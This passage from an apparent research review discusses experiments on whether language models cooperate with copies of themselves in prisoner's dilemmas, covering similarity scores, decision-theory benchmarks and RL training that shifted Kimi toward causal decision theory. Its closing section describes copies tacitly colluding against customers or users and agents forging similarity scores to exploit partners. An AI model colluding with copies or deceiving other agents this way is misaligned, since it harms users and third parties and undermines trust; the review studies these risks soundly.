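Once the prompt named a source for the similarity score, Claude Haiku's cooperation no longer fell to zero at 100%. It rose steadily with the score and was high from about 60% upwards. A few sentences about the score's source therefore reversed the model's behaviour at 100% similarity, the closest this experiment comes to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

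### Can models judge the likeness themselves?

The researchers next replaced the invented scores with measured ones. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four sets: a personality test, a set of moral choices, a set of expert-level academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and the questions about Newcomb-like problems. One score for each pair of models was how often they gave the same answer. For the other, each model read its partner's answers, explanations or both, and estimated how similar the two models were. It did not see its own answers or know that it would later use the estimate in a game.

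Nearly all the scores were between 62% and 99%. The exception was the agreement rate on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often gave different answers. Yet they rated themselves as highly similar on that exam too, and their ratings were higher when they read each other's explanations than when they saw only the answers.

The models then played the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. The table shows the share of their choices that were cooperative, which equals their mean payoff minus 1.

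| Source of the questions | Agreement rate | Own rating, from answers and explanations | Own rating, from answers only | Own rating, from explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 43% | 55% | 71% | 62% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% | 40% | 80% |
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% | 67% | 70% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2% | 62% | 41% | 57% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never cooperated when they saw their agreement rate, but cooperated 62% of the time when they relied on their own ratings. The ratings may have been reasonable, since two models can approach a hard mathematics problem in the same way and still get different answers. But the case for cooperating depends on whether the players' decisions match, and a similar style of explanation is weak evidence that they will.

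More seriously, the ratings varied much more with the judge than with the partner. If a judge gives nearly every partner a high score, its scores don't distinguish partners that will cooperate from those that won't. Even GPT 5.4 mini received high scores, although it had defected at every level of stated similarity. A model that cooperated with GPT 5.4 mini on the basis of such a score would probably get nothing.

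Agreement rates can also be misleading. One of the moral questions is whether a lifeguard should rescue a struggling swimmer or ignore them. Nearly everyone would give the same answer, so agreement on questions like this shows little about how two models would play a prisoner's dilemma. Even random answers to the moral questions would agree 49.4% of the time. A better test would compare the models' choices in many similar games and check whether they change those choices for the same reasons.

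Researchers have also studied whether models recognise their own writing. Long and Teplica summarise conflicting results from 2024. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own text from text by other models and by people, and that models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. Tim Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answers to questions and found that they could not do so consistently. The models seemed to pick whichever answer they judged best. A model that reliably recognised its own writing would still have to infer that the writer would choose as it does, and then work out what follows from that.

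Models may do better when they can observe each other's play. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, the cooperating agents that Meulemans and colleagues studied inferred how similar they were from their full record of play against each other, or from how each had played against the same preset opponents. Unlike a personality test, such a record contains the kind of choice that the agent is trying to predict. It also contains more information than a single number, so the agent may be predicting its partner's choice from the partner's past behaviour without considering how similar they are. Using preset opponents helps to rule out direct reciprocity, because the two agents have not yet helped or harmed each other.

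### What models say about decision theory

Researchers can also ask models directly which decision theory they accept. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now known as DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions test whether a model can work out what each theory recommends. Others test the model's attitudes, and 130 of these let researchers score an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

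Anthropic used these questions to evaluate Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and found that more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. But *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the results, notes that the model says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. The commentary suggests that the trend is towards another theory, probably FDT, which the questions were not designed to detect. In the comments, the questions' developers agreed that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to almost all of them, so the trend fits either theory.

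The individual answers fit neither theory perfectly. One developer examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and thought FDT gave the same answer as EDT on 13 of them. Some other questions measure more than decision theory. One is whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program she has written will learn to act more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favoured EDT could also think the assistant had no such duty.

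*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in all 100 of their answers to an open question about which decision theory is correct. This unanimity is hard to interpret because the models' training data presumably contains many arguments for FDT, and the models may be giving the view they associate with such questions. These answers also don't show what the models would do in a game with real stakes.

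### Training can change both the choice and the theory

The Kimi experiment gives more direct evidence on how a model's choices relate to its stated views. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts that resembled the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

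If k of the 16 answers are cooperative, the group's average score is k/16, so the group does best when everyone cooperates. But in any mixed group, each defector scores 17/15, or about 1.13 points, more than each cooperator. The training therefore always favours defection, even though the average score falls as the model learns to defect. The training holds the other answers fixed while assessing each one, as a CDT agent holds its copy's choice fixed.

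After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers had trained it only on what to do in particular games, but the effect spread to its views on abstract questions. (Several commenters argued that FDT would also recommend defecting here, because the training rewarded answers only for beating the rest of the group.)

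This result seems to conflict with the trend in Anthropic's evaluation. One of DTBench's developers thinks AI companies are not yet doing much training of this kind. Companies could also reward a group of copies for its total score, which would favour cooperation. Either way, a model's attitude to its copies may depend on how its developer happened to score its answers, and need not reflect its assessment of the arguments.

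Kimi's answers after training were also inconsistent. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where most users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it never answered yes, either before or after training. Mentioning the forum seems to have been enough to make Kimi return to the forum's arguments.

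Even before the training, one of Kimi's answers drew explicitly on existing writing about such puzzles. In the prompt, two stallholders at a fair, both instances of the same model, must each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Kimi first argued for slashing the price because that option dominates. It then cited Hofstadter and superrationality, noted that many puzzles of this kind are designed to elicit cooperation with a copy, and chose to hold the price. A model that reasons like this may be guessing what the puzzle's author wants.

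Imitation makes these experiments weaker evidence of what models would do in unfamiliar situations. An argument can still be a good reason for acting when it is learned from a book, which is how people learn most of their arguments too. The shifting thresholds in the similarity experiments suggest that some models can apply the argument to new payoffs, but their response to coin tosses suggests that they often apply it without checking whether it fits. Researchers could learn more by disguising the game so that the prompt doesn't recall the literature, and by varying whether the copies' decisions are really linked.

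### Collusion and forged similarity

The story about the fair also shows why cooperation between copies may be harmful. If both stallholders hold their prices, they do well, but their customers, who are not in the payoff table, pay more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* warns that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties, and Tewolde argues that researchers should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. Copies could collude in this way without exchanging messages if each expected the other to reason as it did.

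Forged scores are a different danger, because an agent that falsely convinces its partner that they are 100% similar can defect and collect 3 points while the partner gets nothing. Several models in the experiments cooperated based on random numbers, so the forger might not need a plausible source for the score. The paper advises against similarity signals that nobody can verify.

Teaching models to be more sceptical of such scores would protect them from forgers, but would do little to prevent collusion between real copies. Two instances that know they share weights and instructions have better evidence of a match than any score. To prevent collusion, a developer could give the instances different instructions or train them to reason causally about each other, but either change might also stop them from cooperating when cooperation would benefit everyone.
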